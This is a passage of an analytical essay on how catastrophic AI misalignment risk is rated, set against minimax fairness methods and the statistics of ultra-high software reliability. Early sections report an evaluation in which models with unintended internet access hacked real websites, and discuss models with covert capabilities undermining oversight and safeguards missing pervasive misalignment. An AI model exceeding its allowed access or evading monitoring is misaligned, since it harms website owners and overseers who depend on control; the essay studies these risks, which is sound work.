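Anthropic's overall rating of this risk stayed in one category for most of a year. The company called the risk from its deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible" in a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* (2026) reports almost the same wording for Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its model Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company evidently thought the risk had risen, but its scale was too coarse to show the change. The August report raised the rating to "low".

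This was not a measured increase in a failure rate. The two reports covered different models, and Anthropic had changed its description of the threat from "sabotage" in its February *Risk Report* (2026) to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August report. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims imply that the risk from the three types of misalignment is very low, but the company rates it "low" because its uncertainty has increased. He agrees with this adjustment.

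Expected harm gives a good reason for it. Suppose a company's safety argument, if sound, implies a one in a million chance of a catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the chance of a catastrophe would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 11 times the figure that the argument supports. More than 90% of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A company in this position can have a worse risk rating than it had six months earlier even if its models behaved just as well in every test, because it has become less sure of what the tests show.

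### Mowshowitz's objection to the sum

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic publishes these reports and accepts several of their conclusions, but he doubts that the formula contributes much to them. He calls the definition of risk as a sum an "accounting identity", meaning that it is true by definition, because every misalignment is either known or unknown, and an unknown one is either pervasive or context-dependent. He writes about the summing, "I don't know how to do that, or how to use it".

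He is right that an identity provides no evidence about the size of the risk, but it can show where an error would matter. Mowshowitz disputes the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and is unlikely to have mitigated it. $U_j$ in the formula must therefore be the share of harm that gets past the safeguards given that the misalignment exists, which could be much larger than the share that gets past them in general.

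The difference can be large because the factors depend on a shared assumption. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to deliberately undermine oversight. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have such capabilities. If they don't, pervasive misalignment has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a tenth of the harm gets past the safeguards. If they do, the probability is 1 in 10 and all the harm gets past. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages gives about 0.09%. The correct figure is about 0.51%, nearly six times as high. Multiplying the averages for the two gas valves tested on the same day produced a smaller error of the same kind.

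Mowshowitz also cites figures that do yield an ordinary failure rate. In an evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases, or about one known incident per 47,000 cases. The rate has a clear population and count, but it covers failures far smaller than a catastrophe, and no established method converts it into a rate of catastrophic failure.

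The incidents are better evidence about detection. Anthropic found them only in a large review after a separate incident at OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misalignment promptly. His doubt seems fair, and accepting it would mean using a higher value in the formula for the share of harm that gets past safeguards. But we can't tell from the incidents how much higher, because Anthropic might monitor its most dangerous systems more closely than its evaluations.

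### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these documents. For its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used Anthropic's published and unpublished material, outside research and its own tests. Those tests included an estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A capability estimate like this can support an argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it does not give the probability that a more capable model would cause one.

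METR's access differed greatly between its reviews of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its review of the section on automated AI research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive non-public data.

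In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be reached while the risk is still low. They also show that knowing whether a company has crossed a capability threshold is not enough to tell whether its risk is acceptable, so it is a mistake to treat the threshold as a limit on risk.

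METR's agreement that the risk was low is useful evidence, particularly because METR had access to data that the public did not. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) values the risk reports for their transparency but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review makes this less of a problem. But agreement that the risk is low is weaker than agreement on its probability, because one reviewer might put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and both might call the risk low.

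### Safety cases and confidence

Some companies want to replace separate test results with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally as good as a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its definition of a safety case requires an argument about risk but does not require a probability.

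OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes successive layers of protection. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them when its staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public. A description of layers does not by itself give a failure probability. Suppose one layer is an emergency stop that can halt a model's output within a minute of an order. The minute measures how fast the stop acts when it works. To compare it with the gas valve discussed earlier, an assessor would also need the probability that the stop fails when ordered.

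Adding such probabilities to a safety case is difficult. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to do so for an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyber misuse. They broke the argument into smaller claims and looked for a way to assign a confidence level to each. One method used several language models to imitate a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models that learned from similar text may all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to justify, although trying to produce it helped improve the argument.

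Even well-founded confidence in each claim can leave much less confidence in the whole argument. Suppose a safety case needs eight claims to be true and its assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all eight are true is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. If the assessors do not know how the claims depend on one another, they can only be sure that the probability is at least

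$$1 - 8 \times 0.05 = 0.60.$$

Guaranteeing that the chance of any error is at most one in a million would require limiting the doubt about each claim to about one in eight million. It is hard to see what track record could justify such confidence in a judgement about a new AI system. These figures are not the probability of a catastrophe, because a conclusion can still hold when one claim is false if other evidence supports it. But they show why a list of plausible claims alone cannot support a target like aviation's one in a billion.

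### Verbal ratings as aggregate claims

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk is an aggregate claim about the expected total harm from all the computations that specific models perform. It does not establish anything with certainty about any single computation. The rating is still an aggregate claim when it is given as a word instead of a number, just as calling a road's accident rate low is still a claim about a rate.

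A reliability target needs a limit as well as a rating. Koessler and colleagues allow for thresholds stated in words, such as a rule that a company may proceed only if it deems the risk low, but they think regulators very rarely use them. Such a rule does little to constrain a company that decides for itself what counts as low. The company could fix this practical weakness by attaching a range of probabilities to each word and committing to stop above a stated level.

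The more serious problem for the objection is that Anthropic's sum combines different kinds of probability. Known misalignment has shown up repeatedly, so an analyst could count incidents and estimate a rate. Unknown pervasive misalignment is something Model 2 either has or does not have, so calling it "very unlikely" expresses a degree of belief about one model. The phrase does not mean that few requests are affected, since pervasive misalignment would by definition affect a broad range of them. More requests to the same model would not supply more independent cases.

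Anthropic argues partly from experience with its earlier models, in which it has not found severe pervasive misalignment. These models are its reference class, meaning the set of similar cases from which it takes the probability. But there are few of them, and the company must assume that misalignment in a more capable successor would be no more common and no harder to detect. Aviation regulators also have to judge whether past aircraft resemble new ones, but they can check those judgements against millions of flight-hours.

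The objection's first premise is correct, since work on catastrophic risk does use expected harm, and the absence of repeated catastrophes is not enough reason to dismiss these ratings. Anthropic's claims are coherent for anyone who accepts probabilities as degrees of belief. The company says only that certain failures are unlikely and that it would probably prevent the harm, which is far weaker than claiming that no failure will occur. But the resemblance to aviation is mostly in the form of the quantity, because an aircraft manufacturer must show that its estimate is below a published number, while Anthropic chooses both the estimate and the word for it.

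## Minimax fairness and the worst-off group

The objection's second premise is that fairness research has its own worst-case criteria. The main support for this premise is minimax fairness, which judges a system by its error rate on the group it serves worst. How much this helps the objection depends on whether a criterion about the worst-off group can also protect a single person whom the system always gets wrong.

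### From Rawls to machine learning

Minimax fairness comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges social arrangements by how the worst-off group fares. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied it to machine learning by treating a model's accuracy as a resource to distribute. They worried about a feedback loop. A speech recogniser that minimises its average error does badly on rare accents. Some people with those accents stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of retraining, one group had almost disappeared from the data.

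In *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro added the condition that it must be impossible to lower one group's error without raising another's, which rules out pointless harm. Around the same time, Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that minimises the error of the worst group. In *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (2023), Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues point out that this method's objective is equivalent to minimax fairness, and that researchers also use it to help models work in new settings. This gives the objection some support, since researchers use the same mathematics for both fairness and reliability.

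### Choosing between three models

Suppose a population has a majority group with 90% of the people and a minority group with 10%, and a company can choose between three models.

| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 15% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A company that minimises average error chooses model A, while one that insists on equal error rates must choose model C. Minimax fairness rules out A but allows either B or C, because the worst group's error is 15% in both. The condition that Martinez and colleagues added leaves only B.

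In a population of a million, moving from A to B prevents 5,000 errors in the minority group and causes 45,000 in the majority group. Someone who adds up harm would accept this only if an error in the minority group were at least nine times as bad as one in the majority group. Moving from B to C causes another 45,000 errors in the majority group and prevents none, so requiring equal error here reduces accuracy without helping either group.

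Equality is not always wasteful. For example, a clinic with a fixed number of appointments can move one from a well-served group to a badly served one. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, when resources are scarce enough, protecting the worst-served group requires correctly selecting the same share of people in every group, so minimax fairness and equality lead to the same result.

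### Training as a game

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give a general method for finding a minimax model. Let $\epsilon_k(h)$ be the average error of model $h$ in group $k$. The aim is to find

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\ \max_{k}\ \epsilon_k(h).$$

The method treats training as a game between a learner, who chooses models, and a regulator, who decides how much each group counts.

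1. The regulator gives each group a weight $\lambda_k$ equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, $\sum_k \lambda_k \epsilon_k(h)$.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\epsilon_k(h)}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The worst-served group's weight grows fastest.
4. They repeat the second and third steps many times. The final system picks one of the learner's models at random for each prediction.

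With the three models above, the learner begins with A because the majority group has 90% of the weight. The minority group's weight grows faster, and the learner switches to B once that weight exceeds the majority's. If the step size in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, the switch happens after 65 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the final system uses A 6.5% of the time and B otherwise, so its error in the minority group is about 15.3%. The learner never chooses C, because B has a lower weighted error whenever the majority group has any weight.

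Diana and colleagues prove that with $K$ groups, $\ln K/(2\epsilon^2)$ rounds bring the worst group's error within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable value. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds with two groups and about 23,000 with 100, so adding groups requires relatively little computation. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model every time. This is realistic for linear regression, but for most classification problems the learner must use approximations.

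### Results on real data

Diana and colleagues tested the method on data about 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years, while protecting groups by race and by sex at the same time. Under the minimax model, the highest error in any group was about 32.5% and the lowest was about 29.5%. Under a method that equalised errors, every group had a higher error, between 38% and 39%.

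That comparison probably overstates how much equalising errors harms the worst-off group. As they explain, errors can be equalised by starting from the minimax model and making it less accurate for the better-served groups. Where the available models allow this, no group's error needs to exceed 32.5%. Some of the gap may therefore come from the particular equal-error method or the simple classifiers they used. The figures are also for the training data.

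Their test on bicycle rentals in Seoul is cleaner because they could solve the regression exactly. Equalising errors across the four seasons raised the error in winter and autumn to the level of the worst seasons, without reducing it in any season.

A minimax model can still perform badly. In the Florida data, the fairest available model misjudged about a third of the worst-served group. Minimax fairness only ranks the available models, and all of them may fail a reliability target. Diana and colleagues also offer a version that minimises overall error subject to a fixed ceiling on every group's error. This ceiling is a worst-group claim, and a regulator could make it a condition of use.

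They applied such ceilings to false positives, which here are people wrongly predicted to reoffend. When they minimised only overall error, the highest false-positive rate in any group was about 37%. A ceiling of 5% raised overall error to 39%, and a ceiling of zero raised it to 44%. A system can reach zero by never predicting that a person will reoffend. It then satisfies a no-failure claim for false positives, but it no longer identifies people who will reoffend, which is what people wanted it to do.

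### Protecting the second-worst group

With many groups, a minimax model can leave every group except the worst with needlessly high errors. The lexicographic fairness of Diana and colleagues addresses this by selecting, among all models that minimise the highest group error, those that minimise the second-highest, then the third-highest, and so on. In the example with three models, it favours B over C because their highest errors are equal but B's second-highest error is lower.

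Such strict priority makes the result sensitive to small measurement mistakes. Diana and colleagues give an example with three groups. One model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another has errors of just over 50%, 0% and 50%. With exact measurements, the rule requires the first model because its highest error is slightly lower. But if an analyst slightly overestimates the lowest achievable maximum error, using each model half the time looks acceptable and gives errors of about 50%, 25% and 25%. The third group's error then rises from 0% to 25% because of a mistake that could be arbitrarily small.

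They therefore define an approximate version that tolerates small estimation errors. Any rule that gives one outcome absolute priority over another has a similar problem when people can only estimate the quantities involved.

### When ordinary training is enough

Specialised minimax training is often unnecessary. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software toolkit for fairness, reports that sufficiently flexible models, such as boosted decision trees and deep networks, tend to perform about as well as possible in every group after ordinary training. Minimax methods then give results indistinguishable from those of ordinary training.

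Their explanation relies on a proof by Singh and colleagues. Suppose a model can identify a person's group and is flexible enough to treat each group differently. If it were not the best available model for some group, a developer could replace its predictions for that group with better ones, reducing the average error. A model that already minimises the average error must therefore be the best for every group. In the example above, a company could use model A for the majority group and model B for the minority group. The errors would be 5% and 15%, with an average of 6%, which is better than any of the three models alone. The trade-off between the groups arose only because everyone had to share one inflexible model. However, Diana and colleagues note that using protected attributes to treat groups separately can be illegal in areas such as credit and insurance.

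Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on 36 datasets with five types of model. Their tests indicated that, for every type, ordinary training was on average less than one percentage point behind minimax training in worst-group accuracy on unseen data. This may be partly because minimax training is difficult. The neural networks they trained with it sometimes had very low accuracy, which they suspect was due to problems with optimisation.

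The result has an exception when the groups depend on the true answer the model is meant to predict, because the model then cannot infer each person's group. Delaney and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts income, dividing people by sex and true income category. Ordinary training gave 86.6% accuracy overall but 59.6% in the worst group. Minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy to 77.9%, and their method raised it to 80.5%, while overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

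The same problem arises for a filter for dangerous requests. The group that matters most is the requests that are actually dangerous, and identifying them is the filter's whole task. Good average accuracy therefore gives little assurance that the filter is accurate on that group.

### How to compare groups

Minimax fairness assumes that one percentage point of error matters equally in every group. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object that some groups are much easier to predict than others. They compare groups by the share of the possible improvement that each receives:

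$$\text{share}_k(h) = \frac{\epsilon_k(b)-\epsilon_k(h)}{\epsilon_k(b)-\epsilon_k(m_k)}.$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is again the error in group $k$, $h$ is the model being assessed, $b$ is a simple baseline such as predicting the average for everyone, and $m_k$ is the best model for that group alone. They then choose the model that makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible.

One test of the new criterion used predictions of North Dakota workers' incomes from their ages. A related worst-case method, which minimises the largest shortfall of any group from its own best model, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers with worse predictions than the baseline. The new criterion gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

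Changing how each group's outcome is measured can reverse a decision. In the three-model example, suppose a simple baseline has an error of 30% in the majority group and 50% in the minority group, and the best achievable errors are 5% and 15%. Under model A, the minority group gets 86% of its possible improvement and the majority group gets all of it. Under model B, the majority group gets only 80%. The relative criterion therefore selects model A, which minimax fairness rejects. A worst-case criterion still requires a judgement about how to compare harms, as a calculation of expected harm does.

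### People who respond to the classifier

The argument for a difference in kind is that a failure rate needs a stable distribution, which an adaptive adversary removes. Fairness researchers have studied a milder form of this problem called strategic classification, in which people change their own data to get a better result. For example, a student who can afford a tutor may raise a test score without becoming much better prepared for college, while the score of an equally prepared student without a tutor stays the same.

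Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, model this as a game with a fixed order. A company first publishes its classifier. Each person then changes their data if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change, and costs differ between groups. The company counts errors after everyone has responded. If $\mathrm{BR}(x,g,h)$ is the best response to classifier $h$ by a person in group $g$ with true data $x$, and $y$ is the correct answer, the group's error is

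$$\ell_g(h) = P\big(h(\mathrm{BR}(x,g,h)) \neq y\big).$$

Suppose a college wants students whose true score is at least 600. Students in the majority group can add up to 50 points through tutoring, while students in the minority group cannot add any. In each group, 10% of students have true scores between 550 and 600, and another 10% between 600 and 650, spread evenly. A threshold of 600 wrongly accepts 10% of the majority group. A threshold of 650 produces no errors for the majority group but wrongly rejects 10% of the minority group. If the majority group makes up 90% of students, the higher threshold minimises average error, at 1%. The minimax threshold is 625, which gives each group an error of 5%.

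Diana and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that raises the bar by the average amount people can manipulate their data. The two performed similarly on most datasets when every group could manipulate its data equally. When smaller groups could manipulate more, the simpler method did much worse. On the worst-group measure, it was about 2.17 times worse on heart-patient data and 1.42 times worse on credit data.

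The work shows that a failure rate can remain meaningful when people adapt to the system, because the company can predict how they will respond. But the model assumes that the company knows each group's costs and that people want only to be accepted. Someone trying to cause a disaster might search for the system's rarest and worst failure, and the company might not know that person's resources or methods.

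Another line of work includes an explicit opponent but limits what it can do. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, considers predictions for a new population, such as the patients of a new hospital. The opponent may combine the relationships between data and outcomes found in the known groups in any proportions. A model that protects the worst group also protects against every such mixture, but not against an opponent that finds a kind of case absent from every known group.

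### Individuals within a group

A group's average error does not show how the errors are spread among its members. Model B misjudges 15% of the minority group. If that group has 100,000 members, each of them might have a 15% chance of being misjudged each time. Or the model might always be wrong about the same 15,000 people. The group's error rate is the same in both cases, so minimax fairness gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

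A supporter of the objection can reply that smaller groups would expose the problem, as dividing Black subjects by sex did in the National Physical Laboratory's tests. If each group contained only one possible input, a worst-group claim would become a per-input bound. The reply is logically correct, and it supports the idea that the two claims differ in degree.

In practice, groups have too few test cases for a reliable error estimate well before they become that small. Diana and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about a group's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people tested. For an error rate of 15%, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 people and about 7 points with 100. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million groups, most of which would contain few or no test cases.

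Methods that do not require a list of groups have a similar limit. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues protects unknown groups, but only those above a minimum size that the developer must choose in advance. With a smaller minimum, it must guard against a much wider range of populations. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of such work, describes Blind Pareto Fairness, a method that covers all "sufficiently large groups". *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method that learns the groups from the data and trains a classifier for each. It is designed so that most members of each group prefer their own classifier to the alternatives, which still allows a minority within the group to do badly.

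Very fine groups also make the minimax criterion less useful for choosing a model. Suppose models A, B and C each always give the same answer for the same person, and the company wants to protect the worst-off tenth of the population, whoever they are. Model A misjudges 6.5% of people, all of whom fall in the worst tenth, so that tenth has an error rate of 65%. Models B and C each misjudge more than a tenth of the population, so their worst tenth has an error rate of 100%. The company would choose A, as it would if it cared only about the average. Singh and colleagues cite a general proof by Zhai and colleagues (2021) that the two aims coincide for models of this type. If the groups shrink to single people, the worst-case error is 100% whether a model makes one mistake or a million. Any per-input limit below 100% then amounts to a claim that the model never fails.

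Dwork and colleagues (2012) proposed a fairness criterion that does apply to every individual, which is that a system should treat similar people similarly. This requires a measure of how similar any two people are, which Hashimoto and colleagues note is hard to define for real tasks. The criterion also requires only consistency, so a system that wrongly rejects everyone satisfies it. It therefore doesn't provide the per-input bound on failure that minimax fairness lacks.

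## Evidence for very small failure probabilities

A regulator who wants a failure rate of one in a billion cannot confirm it by testing, because nobody can run a system for long enough. Fairness auditors have a much smaller version of this problem when they study small groups and run short of test cases. If no feasible test could confirm a target, one might doubt that it is a meaningful rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider one failure in a billion hours a reasonable requirement. They calculate that a system failing at that rate has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A failure rate can have consequences like these even if no one can measure it. It is harder to say what evidence would justify believing that a particular system meets the target.

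### Tests without a failure

The best possible test result is no failures at all. Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability $p$. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

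A system with a failure probability above $3/n$ has less than a 5% chance of passing all $n$ tests. For example, the National Physical Laboratory saw no false positives in 3,914 searches at its stricter match threshold, which gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 on the false positive probability.

To support a limit of one failure per million deployments, a company would need to run about 3 million test deployments without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. This is feasible if each deployment is one short request. If each is a month of work by an AI agent, the tests would take 250,000 years of running time, or 25 years with 10,000 copies working in parallel.

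A target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Even real flights would not be enough. The fleet of 5,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 300 million hours in its whole life. If none of those aircraft ever suffered the failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target.

### Attempts to shorten the tests

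In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered the usual ways around this problem. Their main example is a flight-control program that may fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They would need about three failures, which would take 342 years, to distinguish this program reliably from one that fails ten times as often.

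One possible shortcut is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates a program's reliability from the record of failures as developers test it and fix its faults. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

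Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them removes less risk. In a military control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

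Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they all fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure is 0.36% per hour, more than 300,000 times as high. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

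This can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, each version fails on 1% of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000. Multiplying these rates for two versions gives one joint failure in 100 million inputs, but the true figure is one in a million. The earlier estimate that a stack of ten AI safety techniques would fail with probability one in ten billion has the same weakness, because an input that defeats one technique may be difficult for the others too. Butler and Finelli argue that showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

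A more promising way to reduce the number of tests is to concentrate on dangerous conditions. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a method that first searches for conditions where failures seem likely. It then tests those conditions more often and weights the results by how common they are in normal operation. For example, if failures can occur only in one-thousandth of conditions, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 within those conditions is enough to show a rate below one in a million overall, which takes about 3,000 tests instead of 3 million. This reduction depends on knowing where failures can occur, so DNV's method also takes some tests from normal operation in case the search has missed something.

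### An even chance of an equally long run

The 95% limit describes how often a bad system would pass the tests, but people usually want to know how likely the system being tested is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer that question with Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revises it using the test results.

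Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally plausible. The system then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, which has probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$ if the rate is $\lambda$. The revised distribution over rates is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The probability of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that distribution:

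$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If $t = t_0$, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. It has an even chance of lasting another billion hours only after it has run for a billion hours without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since it makes a thousand failures an hour as plausible as one in a billion hours. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe before a test of only 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gave the system a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

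A developer's record could justify some of that confidence, but usually not enough. If an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a development method, and all $n$ of its products so far have met the requirement, the probability that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in a row, that is about 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones met the requirement. Anthropic's argument from experience with its earlier models relies on similar assumptions.

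### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a probability for every possible failure rate, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that they can justify. It then calculates the lowest confidence supported by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which a safety system may fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that it fails on at most 1 in 100,000, the developers' goal, and has no further opinion about the failure probability. The system then passes $n$ independent tests.

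The least favourable prior makes this success as weak a sign of reliability as possible. It puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, because that is where a system that meets the goal is least likely to pass every test. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, because that is where a system that breaches the limit is most likely to pass. The assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is then at least

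$$\frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n}.$$

This is 88% after 10,000 tests and reaches 95% after about 20,500. The $3/n$ rule would require 30,000 tests for 95% confidence, which has a different meaning under that rule, so an assessor who can defend a modest belief needs about a third fewer tests.

The saving does not make aviation's target testable. Suppose the limit is one failure in a billion hours and the assessor is 75% confident that the rate is at most one in ten billion. A million hours without failure would raise confidence from 75% to only 75.02%. The method still shows how much of the final confidence came from the tests and how much the assessor had before them.

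### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that one test result does not affect the probability of the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor is not quite sure of this. Its target of one failure in 10,000 demands comes from the assessment of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. The paper's three imaginary assessors were between 60% and 83% confident before testing that the system met this target. Each also gave a 5% probability that successes tend to follow successes, and another 5% that successes and failures tend to alternate.

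These doubts made little difference at first. But as failure-free tests accumulated, confidence assuming independence approached certainty, while the conservative figure rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. This happened because successes might cluster, which could occur if the tests are easier than real demands or if the procedure for checking answers overlooks failures.

The same thing happens in the 75% example if the assessor allows a 5% chance that successes cluster. In the worst case, this 5% is the probability that the system breaches the limit and its tests all give the same result. Such a system has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. Confidence after 20,500 tests is then 89% instead of 95%. It peaks at about 90% after 36,000 tests, returns to 75% after about 160,000 and drops to 9% after 500,000. A system that failed on average once in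 100,000 demands would probably have failed several times by then, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

The fall comes partly from the worst-case assumption that a good system is no better than 1 in 100,000. If the assessor were instead 75% confident that the system never fails, the figure would level off at about 94%. It would still not approach certainty, because more tests of the same kind cannot remove doubt about the tests themselves. An assessor would have to investigate that doubt directly, for example by planting known failures to see whether the checking procedure catches them.

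*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the probability that the system will handle its next $m$ demands correctly. It again assumes independent tests but allows for past failures. An assessor who considers every failure probability equally likely needs 4,602 successful demands to be about 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor commits to only three of the probabilities implied by that prior, the worst case can require 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With no past failures, an assessor who fills in a complete prior for convenience can therefore reduce the required testing by a factor of about ten without any new evidence.

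### The probability that there is no fault

Software differs from a valve in that it may contain no dangerous fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this possibility to explain how aircraft certification might justify confidence that testing cannot provide. Let $p_{nf}$ be the probability that the software has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe, and let $q$ be its failure probability per flight if it does have one. The probability of completing $n$ flights without such a failure is

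$$p_{nf} + (1-p_{nf})(1-q)^n.$$

The first term doesn't shrink as the number of flights grows. If certifiers are 99% confident that the software has no dangerous fault, the chance that it never causes a catastrophe is at least 99%, however large the fleet. By comparison, a failure whose probability was exactly at aviation's numerical limit had a 26% chance of occurring in the example fleet.

Prior confidence that software has no faults also lets failure-free operation support stronger predictions. With no prior knowledge, a failure-free run gives an even chance that another run of the same length will be failure-free. With a 90% prior probability that the software has no faults, that chance is at least 97%, even under the least favourable assumption about $q$. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators can reasonably approve a new aircraft in this way. Regulators need enough confidence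 for the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger one.

This account can explain why developers of the most critical aircraft software must do more checks. The current standard has 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that such checks are evidence for a "probability of perfection" and do not directly support any particular failure rate above zero.

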